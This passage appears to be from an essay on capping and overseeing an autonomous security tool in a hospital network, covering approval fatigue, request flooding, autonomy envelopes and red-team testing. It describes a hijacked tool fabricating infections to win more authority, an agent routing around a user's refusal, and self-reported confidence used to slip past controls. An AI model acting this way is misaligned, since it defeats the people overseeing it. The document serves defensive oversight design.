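The override needs its own limit, because otherwise an attacker could bypass the whole procedure by stealing one manager's key. For example, the manager on duty might be allowed to raise the ceiling to 60 isolations an hour for 30 minutes, once a day, with an immediate alert to every key holder.

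Requiring the manager to use a console in the building would keep out remote intruders, but would cause some delay if the manager is at home. The time limit also matters because people forget to undo emergency settings, as when somebody left the key switch unlocked before the TRITON attack.

### People who approve everything

Handing decisions to a person only helps if the person considers them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its permission requests. Most of these requests were probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment. A vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

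An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting that check, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, a 5% refusal rate is low enough that the hospital shouldn't rely on a tired approver.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Some users had turned off review requests because there were hundreds in a session. Others couldn't tell from the command what it would do.

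The hospital should therefore avoid asking someone to approve 44 isolations one by one. A single question about the limit, with a list of the machines and the sensors' evidence, would probably get more attention. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans but only 3% of its individual requests, though the plans may also have had more flaws.

A hijacked tool could keep requesting approval until somebody gives in. To counter this, Kodathala and colleagues limit the number of requests, merge duplicates and lock out a requester after repeated refusals. Flooding their simulated human approver with requests still succeeded 45–60% of the time.

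### A tool that argues for more authority

The tool may also be the main source of information about whether it needs a higher limit. If it reports 200 infected machines, the key holders may reasonably agree to raise the ceiling. But the tool could be hijacked and fabricating the infections, or badly calibrated and flagging clean machines by mistake.

Refusing an agent's request may not stop it either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent continued with a different approach. The person couldn't tell whether it still stayed within the boundary they had tried to set.

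The hospital can reduce the tool's influence by limiting its requests for an increase to a fixed form, with no free text and no messages to individual key holders. The form would list machine numbers, and the key holders would check a sample of them against the sensors and network switches. To pass this check, a false report would have to match data from systems that the tool doesn't control.

Limits can also rise gradually without any deception. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Anthropic's coding agent had added a rule that let it run some commands without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A hospital could similarly raise its limit from 20 isolations to 30 and then 50, with a good reason each time. If every increase expires, someone has to justify it again to keep it.

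### Who should decide at machine speed

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that some attacks are too fast for a person to approve each response. They disagree about how rigidly to set the tool's authority in advance.

Yazdinejad and colleagues want owners to define an "autonomy envelope" of permitted actions, forbidden targets and time limits. The tool would have to ask for authorisation, or switch to a mode with less authority, if it had acted for too long, if its confidence was too low, or if the risk or the effect on outsiders was too high. Burak Oktenli's proposal for military systems has a similar aim. One weakness of the envelope, which a count of isolations avoids, is that the confidence score normally comes from the tool, so a hijacked tool can report complete confidence.

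*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) cites research by Knack and Burke, who found that autonomous agents can contain threats quickly but need explicit authorisation boundaries for irreversible actions.

An article from AFCEA, a US association for military communications, also proposes setting an agent's authority in advance, but more broadly. In its invented example, an analyst spends twenty minutes on an alert, and by then the stolen data is gone. The article would let an agent isolate "any node exhibiting unauthorized lateral movement", meaning any machine that seems to be spreading an intrusion. This would stop the hospital's infection at 64 machines or earlier, but it sets no limit on how many machines the agent may isolate. An attacker who could make healthy machines look infected could use the agent to shut down the network.

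Others think that fixed boundaries favour the attacker. *Why Autonomous Enforcement Must Earn Authority*, from a vendor, argues that such boundaries cover only known kinds of attack, and that a new kind can finish before anyone approves a response. The Cipher Brief's *the limits of human oversight at machine speed*, an opinion article mainly about military AI, argues that a reviewer who cannot check a decision slows the system without making it safer. The article also rejects full autonomy and asks for rules that distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones.

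Speed is a strong argument against requiring human approval, but a much weaker one against a ceiling. An enforcer can check a count in milliseconds, so the first 20 isolations are as fast as they would be without a ceiling. The ceiling helps the attacker only when containing the attack takes more than 20 isolations, or when the attacker has found a way to waste them.

Nyberg and colleagues offer some evidence that people are still useful in slower attacks. Five people with experience of log analysis defended the same network as the automated agents and had the least combined harm from intrusions and disruption, mainly because they handled false alarms better. But the group was small, and the attack took about two hours to reach its goals when nobody defended the network. They would have had little chance against an attack that spread in 27 seconds.

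The hospital can get better evidence about its limit by running the tool on a year of past alerts without letting it act. If the tool would have reached 20 isolations mostly because of false alarms, the limit is working as intended. If stopping several real attacks would have taken more than 20, the hospital should raise the limit for reversible actions first. Past alerts won't include an attacker who knows the limit and plans around it, so the hospital should also hire testers to attack with that knowledge.
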